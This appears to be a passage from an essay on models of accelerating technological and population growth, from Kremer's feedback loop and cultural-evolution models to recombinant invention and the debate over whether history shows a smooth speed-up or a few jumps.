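The species must be inventive, and its members must be able to copy one another and keep what they learn. Octopuses are good at solving puzzles, but they live short, mostly solitary lives and die soon after breeding. They can't pool their discoveries, so each one invents almost as if it were alone. If *g* is 0, the model becomes the ordinary S-curve that biologists use for animals with a fixed food supply.

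Technology must also make a larger population possible, and the population must then grow. If disease or territorial fighting kept the population constant whatever tools the species had, inventions would never lead to more inventors. With *φ* below 1, the percentage growth rate of the species' technology would then slow.

The more a species relies on a resource it can't make more of, the more its technology must improve for each doubling of population. For human farmers this resource was land. A species that depended more on a fixed resource would have a larger 1 − *α*, and its growth would suffer more as invention became harder.

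These exponents could differ between species, though *φ* depends partly on physics and chemistry, which are the same everywhere, so some discoveries are probably hard for any species. But the order in which a species makes discoveries might depend on its senses and surroundings, and all the estimates of *φ* come from human data.

The way birth rates respond to wealth is the most specifically human premise, and it is what broke the loop on Earth.

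### How the loop breaks

In the model so far, population adjusts instantly to better technology, which real populations can't do. If the annual growth rate rises by 0.524 percentage points for each billion people, a population of 10 billion would have to grow by 5.2% a year, but the highest rate ever recorded for the world was 2.1%. When technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person rises.

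Extra income helps more children survive when people are poor, but people have fewer children when they are rich. Economists' explanations for the smaller families include the rising value of parents' time, higher wages for women and the cost of longer schooling. In Kremer's full model, population growth therefore rises for a long time and then falls because people have become rich, even without famine or a shortage of land.

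Only part of this is specific to humans. Every animal has a maximum rate of reproduction, so a loop that keeps accelerating must eventually exceed that rate and make the species richer. What happens next depends on the species. Its members might keep breeding as fast as they can, but even that wouldn't keep technology accelerating forever if *φ* is below 1.

To see why, suppose population grows at a constant rate *n*, and take *ψ* as 1 again. Technology can grow at a constant percentage only if the number of inventors rises just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. That happens when

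growth rate of technology = *n* / (1 − *φ*)

If population growth (*n*) is 1% a year, *φ* is 0.5 and *ψ* is 1, technology grows by 2% a year. For other values of *ψ*, that rate is multiplied by *ψ*. A species that bred at its maximum rate would eventually have fast but steady exponential growth in technology. If its population stopped growing, technology would still improve, but its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero. A constant population could sustain a constant rate of growth only if *φ* were 1.

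Economists call this "semi-endogenous" growth, because research produces it but population growth, which lies outside research, sets its long-run rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a model of this kind, in which saving more or shifting resources into research raises the level of output but can't permanently raise its growth rate.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

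Population growth in rich countries slowed decades ago, but technological growth has slowed much less than the formula might suggest, apparently because a rising share of people do research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured how much this extra effort has achieved.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces, called research productivity. For the United States, it measures growth by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. It measures research effort by spending on research and other intellectual property, divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country has to double its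 research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

Research productivity also fell in nearly every narrower field studied. Keeping up Moore's law came to require 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In crop breeding, research productivity fell by about 5% a year on average, although it rose on one measure for cotton. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the companies sampled.

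Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement in productivity. Any *φ* below 1 makes such ideas harder to find, even if past discoveries help later research. The researchers acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Their figures do imply a low *φ* for the whole economy, though, of about −2.4. At that value, if research effort stopped growing, productivity growth of 1.5% a year would halve in about 20 years and fall to a quarter in about 60. For computer chips, *φ* is about 0.8. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the number of researchers grew so fast, but difficulty rose less than in any other field where the team could estimate it. Chips, Kurzweil's main example, were therefore an unusually favourable case.

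Putting −2.4 into Kremer's formula gives an exponent of −0.13 if land's share is a third, so population growth would have slowed. If land's share is a tenth, the exponent is 0.66, and growth would have accelerated strongly. Modern estimates of *φ* therefore can't show by themselves whether the ancient loop would accelerate. They also come from an age of professional laboratories. Kremer's own estimate of *φ* was 0.4. He treated the whole population as inventors, and it grew by only about 1% a year in the leading economies. Counting professional researchers instead, whose numbers grew much faster, makes ideas look much harder to find.

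### Two replies

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) argues that growth per researcher could be falling because something prevents new ideas from raising output, even though research produces as many ideas as ever. The paper tests this with records of American firms from 1977 to 2021, using patents as a measure of ideas.

Patents per dollar of research spending rose over the period. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents, and by the mid-2010s the figure was 4.8%. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker didn't weaken. But there was a fall in the part of that growth that patents and the firm's other measured characteristics couldn't explain.

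Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. Even if patents were a perfect measure, their result would conflict less with the earlier one than the papers' titles suggest, because they counted new ideas per unit of research, while the earlier team measured percentage growth per unit of research. If *φ* is between 0 and 1, the first measure rises while the second falls. The new evidence is hard to reconcile with a *φ* of −2.4, but it does not support a *φ* above 1.

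The fall in the unexplained part of growth could come from regulation or changes in competition, for example. Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may be benefiting less from other firms' ideas. That would be a bigger problem for Kremer's argument, which relies on people using ideas they didn't invent.

Ekerdt and Wu accept that research productivity has fallen but argue that part of the fall is temporary. The share of American workers doing research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people went into research first, the newcomers lowered researchers' average ability. From data on earnings and on people who moved in and out of research, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that this average fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The decline stops once the share of researchers stops rising. Predicted long-run growth is 1.85 times higher when this is taken into account.

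That correction would turn a *φ* of −2.4 into about −0.8, and Kremer's exponent would be around 0.4 even with a land share of a third. The correction assumes that earnings are a good guide to research ability, which is debatable. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu add evidence from patents. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations for their early patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They warn that the gap may partly reflect experience, since each generation has more to learn before it can contribute.

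Neither reply removes the need for more researchers. If one worker in a hundred did research today, doubling that share every 13 years would make every worker a researcher in about 90 years. *Where I have landed on ideas getting harder to find*, a Progress Forum post, points out that people's ability to find ideas has generally improved faster than ideas have become harder to find, and says there is no reason for this to change. But the population was also growing for most of history, and that growth may soon end.

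### If population falls

A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. In United Nations figures from 2019, high-income countries averaged 1.7, with Japan at 1.4 and Italy at 1.3. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what would happen to technology if the world average also fell below replacement.

In Jones's model, a constant population raises its living standards without limit, though growth keeps slowing if *φ* is below 1. But a population that shrinks by a constant percentage each year produces only a finite amount of new knowledge, however long it lasts. If income growth and population decline both start at 1% a year, income eventually levels off at 60–90% above today's, using values of *φ* from the research on falling productivity. Even with *φ* at 1, it levels off at 2.7 times today's. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

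The difference between slightly more and slightly fewer than two children per woman therefore matters a great deal in the long run. But Jones doesn't claim that fertility will stay low, and he notes that groups with large families may come to make up more of the population. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) considers whether a shrinking population could get poorer and start having more children again. Kremer's loop might then restart, but only after people had lost much of what they had gained.

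In the nearer term, research could grow without more births if more countries took part in it, or if machines did it, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts. Adding countries would be a one-off gain, because the number of countries is limited. The models in this section treat technology as a single quantity, *A*, and leave out how inventors combine existing ideas to make new ones.

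## Can sharing and recombining ideas make invention run away?

Kremer's model assumes that every invention stays available to everyone permanently. But each generation has to learn its skills from the one before, and people often copy badly. Human groups have still built up skills that nobody could reinvent alone in one lifetime. Anthropologists call this build-up cumulative culture.

### Copying the best

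In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled when a group's skills improve despite inaccurate copying. He wanted to explain why Tasmania's people seem to have lost technologies after rising seas cut them off from Australia, but the model applies to any group of learners.

Imagine *N* people who all try to copy the best net-maker among them. Most of their nets turn out worse than the original. A few turn out better, through a lucky mistake or an experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those.

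Two numbers describe the copying. The typical shortfall, *α*, is how far the most common result falls below the skill of the person copied. The spread, *β*, is how much results vary between learners. (This *α* has nothing to do with the one in Kremer's model.) Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. In that case:

- The best of *N* people is better than the average person by about *β* ln *N*.
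- The average copy is worse than the original by *α* − *βε*, where *ε* is a constant of about 0.577.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

change in average skill per generation = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

Skill holds steady when this is zero, so the critical population is

*N*\* = e^(*α*/*β* − *ε*)

Skill improves in a larger group and declines in a smaller one. The ratio *α*/*β* is high for skills that are hard to learn, such as making a boomerang, and low for easy ones. The last two columns of the table give the change in skill per generation, in units of *β*.

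| *α*/*β* | Critical population | Change with 1,000 learners | Change with 10,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 80 | +2.5 | +4.8 |
| 7 | about 600 | +0.5 | +2.8 |
| 9 | about 4,500 | −1.5 | +0.8 |

A group of 1,000 can therefore keep improving its simple tools while it loses its complicated ones. In Henrich's model, if people learn mostly from their parents, skills change more slowly in either direction, but the critical population stays the same.

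Each generation's gain in skill depends on population only through its logarithm, so doubling the group adds 0.69*β* to the gain, whether it grows from 100 to 200 people or from 1 billion to 2 billion. If the population is constant, skill rises or falls by the same amount every generation. The model can produce progress or loss, but not runaway growth.

Adding Kremer's loop, in which better technology supports more people, could change this. The result depends on how much each unit of skill raises population, which Henrich leaves open. If population rises in proportion to skill, ln *N* rises so slowly that the percentage growth of skill eventually falls. If each unit of skill instead raises population by a fixed percentage, ln *N* rises in step with skill. A group above the critical size then follows the double exponential pattern that Roodman found in Lee's model, in which growth speeds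 up but does not reach infinity in a finite time.

### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, compare a society to a brain whose neurons are people. They argue that an invention doesn't need a heroic genius, just as a thought doesn't need one particular neuron. A collective brain is more inventive when people have more contact with each other, copy more accurately and try a wider variety of things. These correspond to a higher *N*, a lower *α* and a higher *β*.

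Culture can improve all three. Writing makes copying more accurate, for instance, and the internet puts more people in contact. This is a feedback loop, but accuracy can only improve until copying is perfect. Perfect copying would also stop progress in Henrich's model, because *β* would be zero and nobody would do better than the person they copied.

Muthukrishna and Henrich cite evidence that the benefits of population size grow much faster than logarithmically. In one set of data, a city with twice as many people has more than twice as many new patents. However, inventive people move to big cities, so this doesn't show what would happen if the world's population doubled. Muthukrishna and Henrich also expect larger and better-connected populations to be innovating faster than ever, and point out that countries have been adopting new technologies increasingly quickly for 200 years. That is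 good evidence that ideas are spreading faster, but weaker evidence that people are inventing faster.

A species may also find it difficult to develop a collective brain. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* simulated the evolution of brains and learning together. Cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate if the simulated animals already learned from one another, but copying had to be nearly perfect if they started out learning mostly alone. The simulation's assumptions were deliberately unfavourable to social learning, so the real thresholds may be lower.

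### Experiments with groups

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues showed players of a computer game how to make an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then had them play in groups of 2 to 16. The larger groups forgot less, improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

The review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which people learned difficult tasks, such as knot-tying, from the previous "generation" of participants. Skill improved much more over the generations when people could learn from five predecessors instead of one. According to Muthukrishna and Henrich, learners also combined techniques from several people instead of copying only the best. When the first generation were experts, skill fell faster and further if learners had fewer people to copy.

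An experiment with paper planes had the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, planes flew further over the generations when each participant learned from one predecessor, but not when they learned from two or four. The larger groups had better planes to copy but didn't use them, perhaps because they had too many designs to remember. Henrich's model assumes that learners can recognise the best example and concentrate on it, which is not always true.

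All these groups were tiny, so the experiments can show whether having a few more people to learn from helps, but not whether the benefit would keep growing in a population of millions.

### Combining old ideas

Recombining ideas seems more likely than copying them to make invention run away, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist Brian Arthur argued that new technologies are combinations of older ones, sometimes using newly discovered natural effects. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and the wine press.

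That example comes from *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022), which also cites evidence on how common such combinations are. In the 1800s, half of American patents combined existing technologies in a new way, and in recent decades over 75% have.

If an inventor can either include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, there are 2^*N* possible recipes. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes, twenty give about a million, and 300 give far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these recipes are useless, like chicken ice cream, an example Jones attributes to the economist George Akerlof.

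### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses "the adjacent possible" to mean everything that is one step away from what already exists. In 1850 the telephone was arguably one step away, but the smartphone was not. Kauffman and several colleagues expressed this idea as an equation.

Suppose there are *M* items, and let *c* be the chance that someone can turn a single item into something new. The chance that a given pair of items makes something new is *c*², for three items it is *c*³, and so on. Adding up the successes from every possible combination gives

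new items per step = (1 + *c*)^*M* − 1

With *c* at 0.01, one item in 100 leads to something new by itself, and so does one pair in 10,000.

| Existing items (*M*) | New items per step | Growth per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | about 2,100% |

The number of items takes about 190 steps to grow from 10 to 100 and about 50 more to pass 1,000. Within a few more steps, it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is much faster than hyperbolic growth.

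The explosion depends on large combinations. At *M* = 1,000, a typical new item combines about ten old ones. If new items could come only from single items and pairs, 1,000 items would produce just 60 new ones per step, though growth would still lead to a finite-time singularity.

In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) studied several versions of the equation and found that most produced the same long plateau followed by an explosion. They also modelled the loss of old items. In one example that started with two items, the explosion came after 85 steps if nothing was lost and after 94 if 0.1% of items disappeared at each step. If 1% disappeared at each step, the whole collection died out. The threshold between explosion and extinction was 0.5%, and loss rates very close to it only delayed one outcome or the other.

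Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, added chance to the model. They were trying to explain why our ancestors' technology changed so slowly after the first stone tools, about 2.6 million years ago, and then took off. In their version, a collection close to the dividing line can either explode or die out at random. If real technology worked like this, two civilisations could start out the same, and technology could take off in one and die out in the other.

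In another version, people often improve single items but rarely combine them. Growth is then almost perfectly exponential until the explosion, and Cortês and colleagues found essentially no warning of it in the curve. This makes the theory hard to test, because a long record of steady exponential growth would be compatible with an explosion next year.

### Population and patents

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) fits versions of the equation to several datasets, including world population and American patents.

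For population they kept only the pairs, which makes the growth rate proportional to population. The resulting hyperbolic growth fits the data fairly well. They justify using pairs by saying that reproduction takes two people, but a woman doesn't have twice as many children because there are twice as many men. Kremer's model produces the same curve for a more believable reason.

Their model of economic output also does little to test recombination. They assumed that output grows in proportion to output times population, then used the historical tendency for output to rise with the square of population. Together these give a *B* of 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate. They also fitted the full equation to the milestone lists of Modis and Panov, but that fit has the same problem as Korotayev's.

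Patents are more informative because they really are combinations of technologies. The patent office labels each one with codes for the technologies it uses. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of patents has grown roughly exponentially since about 1900, while the number of different codes grew linearly until 1980. The number of patents therefore grew exponentially with the number of codes, as expected if patents are combinations of codes.

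This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything that grows exponentially over time will also look exponential when plotted against something that grows linearly, whether or not one is made out of the other. The data are better evidence against a runaway. The simplest version of the equation assumes that every new item immediately becomes an ingredient for more, but American inventors produced patents much faster than they produced new kinds of technology to combine.

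The physicist Ricard Solé and colleagues proposed that the explosion could also be avoided if technologies age and stop being used as ingredients in new ones. But research that Jones cites found that more than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. Ageing therefore seems too weak to be the main explanation, unless old technologies appear in new patents much less often than they used to.

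Bellina and colleagues also point out that the equation's solution becomes infinite only if time is continuous. If time moves in steps, every value is finite, but the prediction is no more realistic. In the most extreme example from Cortês and colleagues, where every combination works, two items become about 10^38 in four steps.

Their warning about dates is more useful. Someone who fitted a hyperbolic curve to population data in Charlemagne's time would have predicted a singularity about 300 years ahead, and someone in Napoleon's time would have predicted one about 30 years ahead.

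### Who tries all the combinations?

The equation leaves out the inventors who have to try the combinations. At *M* = 1,000 and *c* = 0.01, about 2,600 of the new items in a single step are successful combinations of exactly ten old ones. There are 2.6 × 10^23 combinations of that size, and eight billion people trying one each per second would need about a million years to search them all.

The economist Martin Weitzman had identified this problem much earlier, in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He compared invention to crossing existing plants to breed new varieties, and argued that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn a huge supply of possible ideas into usable ones. Once that limit applies, having more possible combinations makes no difference to growth.

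Suppose each inventor can test a fixed number of combinations a year, and a fixed share of those combinations work. The number of inventions per year then depends only on the number of inventors, however many ideas already exist. This is Kremer's population loop with *φ* at 0. Cortês and colleagues suggest adding to their equation a limit based on the number of inventors, but leave that for later work.

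The quality of the best combinations also matters. Jones treats each recipe's productivity as a random draw and assumes that people use only the best recipe found so far. With an exponential distribution, where very good recipes are very rare, the best of *K* recipes is on average about ln *K* + 0.577 times as good as the average recipe. Henrich's model has the same expression because it also concerns the best of many. The best of a thousand recipes is 7.5 times as good as the average, and the best of a million is only 14.4 times as good.

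If the number of tested recipes, *K*, grows exponentially, productivity therefore rises by a constant amount each year, and its percentage growth falls towards zero. To get steady exponential growth, Jones assumes that the number of ingredients, *N*, grows exponentially and that researchers can evaluate every recipe made from them. Then *K* is 2^*N* and its logarithm is proportional to *N*, so productivity grows exponentially at the same percentage rate as *N*.

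That is a very generous assumption, since 100 ingredients already make about 10^30 recipes. It could be roughly true only if researchers can rule out nearly all combinations without trying them. Science helps with this, because a chemist who understands why one reaction fails can skip thousands of similar ones.

A runaway is more likely if a few combinations are far better than the rest. If the quality of recipes follows a Pareto distribution, which has many more extreme values, the best of *K* recipes improves with a power of *K* instead of its logarithm. Exponential growth in the number of recipes tested would then be enough for productivity to grow exponentially, and testing every combination would make productivity explode.

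With a Pareto distribution, the same number of valuable ideas each year would keep growth steady, because each one is a large improvement, but if large improvements are rarer, the number has to keep rising. Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all increased substantially, which supports the second case. Patent numbers also depend on the law and on companies' tactics, so the evidence isn't decisive.

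Recombination probably can't make invention run away by itself. It gives inventors a practically endless supply of combinations to try, but the pace of invention depends on how many they can try and how well they choose. For invention to run away, the capacity to test combinations would also have to grow very quickly, through more inventors or machines that do some of the searching.

### Too much contact

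When all the members of a group share everything, they tend to settle on the first good idea and stop looking for others. A group with a limited number of tries then risks wasting many of them, because everyone tries the same thing.

Derex and Boyd (2015, *The foundations of the human cultural niche*) ran a computer experiment in which people and learning bots made virtual objects. Groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. They did best when the population was large and only partly connected, which let separate groups develop different ideas and then exchange them.

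*Cultural selection shapes network structure* describes a mathematical model with a similar trade-off. Larger populations kept more skills, while more connected ones became better at fewer skills. The change came abruptly, at about five contacts per person. The model suggests that connecting a society can make it look more advanced in what it already does but leave it with fewer skills to combine later.

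Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that too much contact can reduce variety, but they think real societies are far from that point, since most people in the world have no contact with one another. That seems right for humanity as a whole, but less obviously so for research fields where everyone reads the same papers, and such fields produce much of modern invention.

### Populations of AI agents

Simulations let researchers run the same history many times. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, used a game in which players combine elements to make new ones, such as steam from water and fire. Ten simulated players started with four elements and had 150 turns. Each could receive at most 20 messages per turn about combinations others had tried.

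The researchers used a language model to write and improve programs that decided who should hear about what. The best program led to 37% more discoveries than the best standard way of sharing. Successful programs tended to pass on recent discoveries and rare elements, and some also warned players about combinations that had already failed. Several kept groups apart at first and let them share more later.

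The benefit of sharing depended on the content of the messages. When the researchers kept the timing and the network but chose the messages at random, average discoveries in the top programs fell from 88 to 67, no better than without sharing. More contact is therefore not enough when attention is limited, which may also explain what went wrong with the paper planes.

Testing was a bottleneck even in this small world. Ten players with 150 turns each have 1,500 attempts, but 88 elements can make more than 3,900 pairs. The game also has only 720 elements, so discovery has to slow down eventually, and the experiment can't show whether invention would run away in a world without such a limit.

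*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on human and AI groups, reports that making a group of AI agents larger or more diverse helps up to a point and then does harm, as it does in human groups. How well each agent searches also matters. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups of 16 agents looked for the highest point on a hidden landscape. Agents using a standard statistical search method found a near-best point more often by round 5 than the best language-model agents did by round 15.

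*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to open-ended invention. Its language-model agents could make written artefacts and leave them for others to find. Making many artefacts was not enough to build a culture, and long, branching lines of descent appeared only when agents kept reusing and extending earlier work. When agents could pass things on only through messages, those lines stayed short and broken. This supports the idea that lasting records matter. But the study measured how artefacts descended from one another, not whether useful inventions came at an increasing rate, and its agents had already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

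## Has technology on Earth sped up steadily or in a few jumps?

Kremer argues that more people means faster invention. If so, population should have grown hyperbolically for as long as people used better technology to feed more children. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, noticed this pattern long before Kremer explained it. In *Science* on 4 November 1960, they extrapolated it to an infinite human population on Friday, 13 November 2026.

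### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that crowding could have the opposite effect on a species whose members can talk to one another, since they can work together against nature. From 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, they got a *B* of 1.01, which is almost exactly hyperbolic growth. Their curve was

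population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Each doubling on this curve takes about half the time left before the singularity. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the predicted doubling time as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

The exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

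The table compares the curve with the actual population. The historical figures come from *News just in* (Hart, 2026), and the latest from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

| Year | Curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1805 | 0.85 billion | 1 billion |
| 1926 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 2022 | about 40 billion | 8 billion |
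| 2026 | about 200 billion in January | 8.3 billion in October |

For more than thirty years after 1960, the world had more people than the curve predicted. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 follow-up "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. After that, the curve rose much more steeply than population did.

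Growth had begun to slow well before that. Hart notes that population took 121 years to grow from 1 billion to 2 billion, 48 years to reach 4 billion, and another 48 to reach 8 billion. Under hyperbolic growth, the last doubling would have taken about 24 years. The percentage growth rate peaked in 1968. Since 1960, yearly births have fallen from 32 per 1,000 people to 16, and the average number of children per woman has fallen from five to 2.2.

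The 1960 paper had proposed almost exactly this: a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. It mentioned taxing larger families as one method. Cohen says von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Von Foerster had at least considered smaller families, but he expected them to be extremely difficult to bring about.

The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at von Foerster's "doomsday" equation in *Science* in 2026 ("Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark"). Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says that Birchenall covers the equation's successes and eventual failure but misses that it was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha had discussed the original paper with von Foerster, and thinks its larger point was that you can't use past data to predict a system that regulates itself.

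This is a good defence of von Foerster, but it makes extrapolating a growth curve harder to justify. His equation fitted nearly two thousand years of data, then failed within forty years because of a change in family size that did not show in the data. It also fails in the distant past, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### A million years in one equation

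Kremer used population estimates from one million BC to 1990 to compare the population growth rate in each period with the population at the start of that period. The growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population.

Extending that line from the 5.3 billion people alive in 1990 gives a singularity about 36 years later, in 2026. This matches von Foerster's date, but both men were fitting much the same history, so the agreement is less remarkable than it seems. Kremer didn't expect the line to continue, because richer people have smaller families.

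Roodman's model of total economic output includes random shocks, such as a plague or a good century. A shock changes the size of the economy, which changes how fast it grows afterwards, so its effect on output can last a very long time.

Roodman's *B* of 0.55 means that each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before. After the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next ones would take about 13, 9 and 6 years, and output would become infinite around 2060. His median date for this is earlier, 2047, because his fitted curve has the economy growing faster than it is. A singularity in 2047 would require output to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but it grew by an average of 3.7% a year over the previous two decades.

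The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that history consists of a few growth modes, which are long periods of roughly steady growth separated by jumps to a faster rate.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

In Hanson's model, the present economy is still a mixture of farming and industry, so world output doesn't yet double every 6.3 years. If another jump of the same size followed, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson expected very large changes within a century, but he had data on only two jumps, which are a poor guide to the size or date of a third.

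Steady acceleration and jumps may lead to similar futures. In the discussion under Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman extends Hanson's reasoning to the jump after next, which could come within days and bring a doubling time of seconds. A series of jumps would then also end in something like a singularity.

### Why the shape matters

Steady acceleration would be stronger evidence than a few jumps that civilisations generally accelerate. If one equation with fixed parameters describes growth from foraging to factories, then the particular inventions along the way can't have mattered very much. People would have found something to speed up growth even without wheat or the steam engine. Another species with the same feedback loop between population and ideas would probably make different discoveries and still accelerate.

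If growth was flat for thousands of years and then jumped, each jump needs an explanation, and its cause might be rare. If a foraging species had a one in ten chance of ever taking up farming, and a farming species had a one in ten chance of ever industrialising, only one foraging species in a hundred would industrialise. Members of that species might look back and think industrialisation had been inevitable.

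But a jump can also be inevitable. A pan of water on a hot stove warms gradually and then predictably boils. Farming might likewise have been bound to start once there were enough people and the climate was suitable.

Smooth acceleration in world output can also come from a single chance event in one region. If a region with 1% of the world's output happened on something that made it grow by 3% a year, while everywhere else grew by 0.1%, world growth would be 0.13% a year at first, 0.5% after a century and 2.3% after two. The world totals alone would show two centuries of steady acceleration, although neither part of the world had changed its growth rate since the start.

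The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes the same process in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, but uses it to explain why history seems to have jumps. A small group pulls ahead, and few people notice until it makes up much of the world economy. Whether this looks like a curve or a jump depends on how closely we look, and for most of history we can't look very closely.

### Where the early figures come from

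Garfinkel traced the early population figures to their sources and found that most were guesswork. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's estimates between 10,000 BC and 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Even modern figures can be unreliable. Garfinkel recalls that in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

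Christiano agrees that much of the historical data is made up and adds that the people who made it up often relied on their own ideas of how populations grow. Anyone who fits a growth model to such figures may be rediscovering those ideas.

The errors in the population estimates are large enough to change the answer. Kremer puts world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Christiano says that if the year 1 figure were off by a factor of 1.5, it would matter a great deal, and he thinks the real error could easily be larger. The table shows the effect of changing only that figure.

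| Population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to 1 | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% |
| 170 million | 0.038% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

In the top row, growth more than doubles after the year 1. In the bottom row, it slows down.

Kremer's theory differs from its rivals mainly in what it predicts for the period before the Industrial Revolution. Everyone agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. A one-off change at that time would also make growth rise with population in Kremer's regression, because both have been far higher since 1800 than before. The evidence would favour his theory over the others only if growth was already speeding up in earlier times. Garfinkel found no clear sign of this in the figures up to 1700, and concluded that a single change around the Industrial Revolution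 fits the evidence at least as well.

He also looked at archaeological evidence, including studies that estimate population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. These studies don't depend on guesses about world population. They often show a burst of growth at some point between 10,000 BC and the year 1, which they typically link to the start of intensive farming in the region. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that this evidence can't help decide between the two views at all. Christiano trusts it even less, because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind, so more remains need not mean more people.

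Garfinkel's other reason for doubt is that growth seems to have worked differently in different eras. He thinks human evolution may have driven much of the growth among foragers, who couldn't build up much property on the move. Farmers could clear land, improve their crops and keep more draft animals. Modern economies have fossil fuels and organised research. He finds it hard to believe that one equation covers all these eras, with everything else treated as random error.

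In Kremer's model, if past discoveries make the next percentage gain in technology harder, then today's population with the tools of 10,000 BC would soon make faster progress than we do. Garfinkel admits that this stretches the theory unfairly, but it is still a useful test because a model that holds for any inventive population should hold for this one. Eight billion foragers would have no writing, and most of them would never hear of one another's inventions.

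Roodman replies that economists already count institutions and culture as part of technology. Larger populations contain more societies, which try different arrangements and copy the ones that work, so laws and customs could improve faster for the same reason that tools do. This broad definition makes Kremer's equation more believable but also harder to test, because almost any cause of growth can count as technology.

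### What the critics of the critique accept

Christiano provisionally accepts that the population figures for the year 1 are too poor to show acceleration. He had argued that if population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. Nobody thinks it grew that much, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase, which is much more believable.

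Without those figures, he says, we mostly have to rely on what we believed beforehand, and he thinks steady but noisy acceleration was the better starting point. A model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also thinks people take the jumps seriously mainly because they have heard of an agricultural and an industrial revolution, and that this reason is no more reliable than the guesses Garfinkel rejects.

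The figures since 1500 are better, and Christiano points out that they look like continuous acceleration and fit very badly with Hanson's steady rates. Garfinkel answers that a change from one kind of economy to another could easily take several centuries and look messy while it happened. The period also began with an unusual event, the spread of maize and potatoes by ship from the Americas to the rest of the world. These crops may have caused much of the rise in population before 1800, and they could have arrived at a different time.

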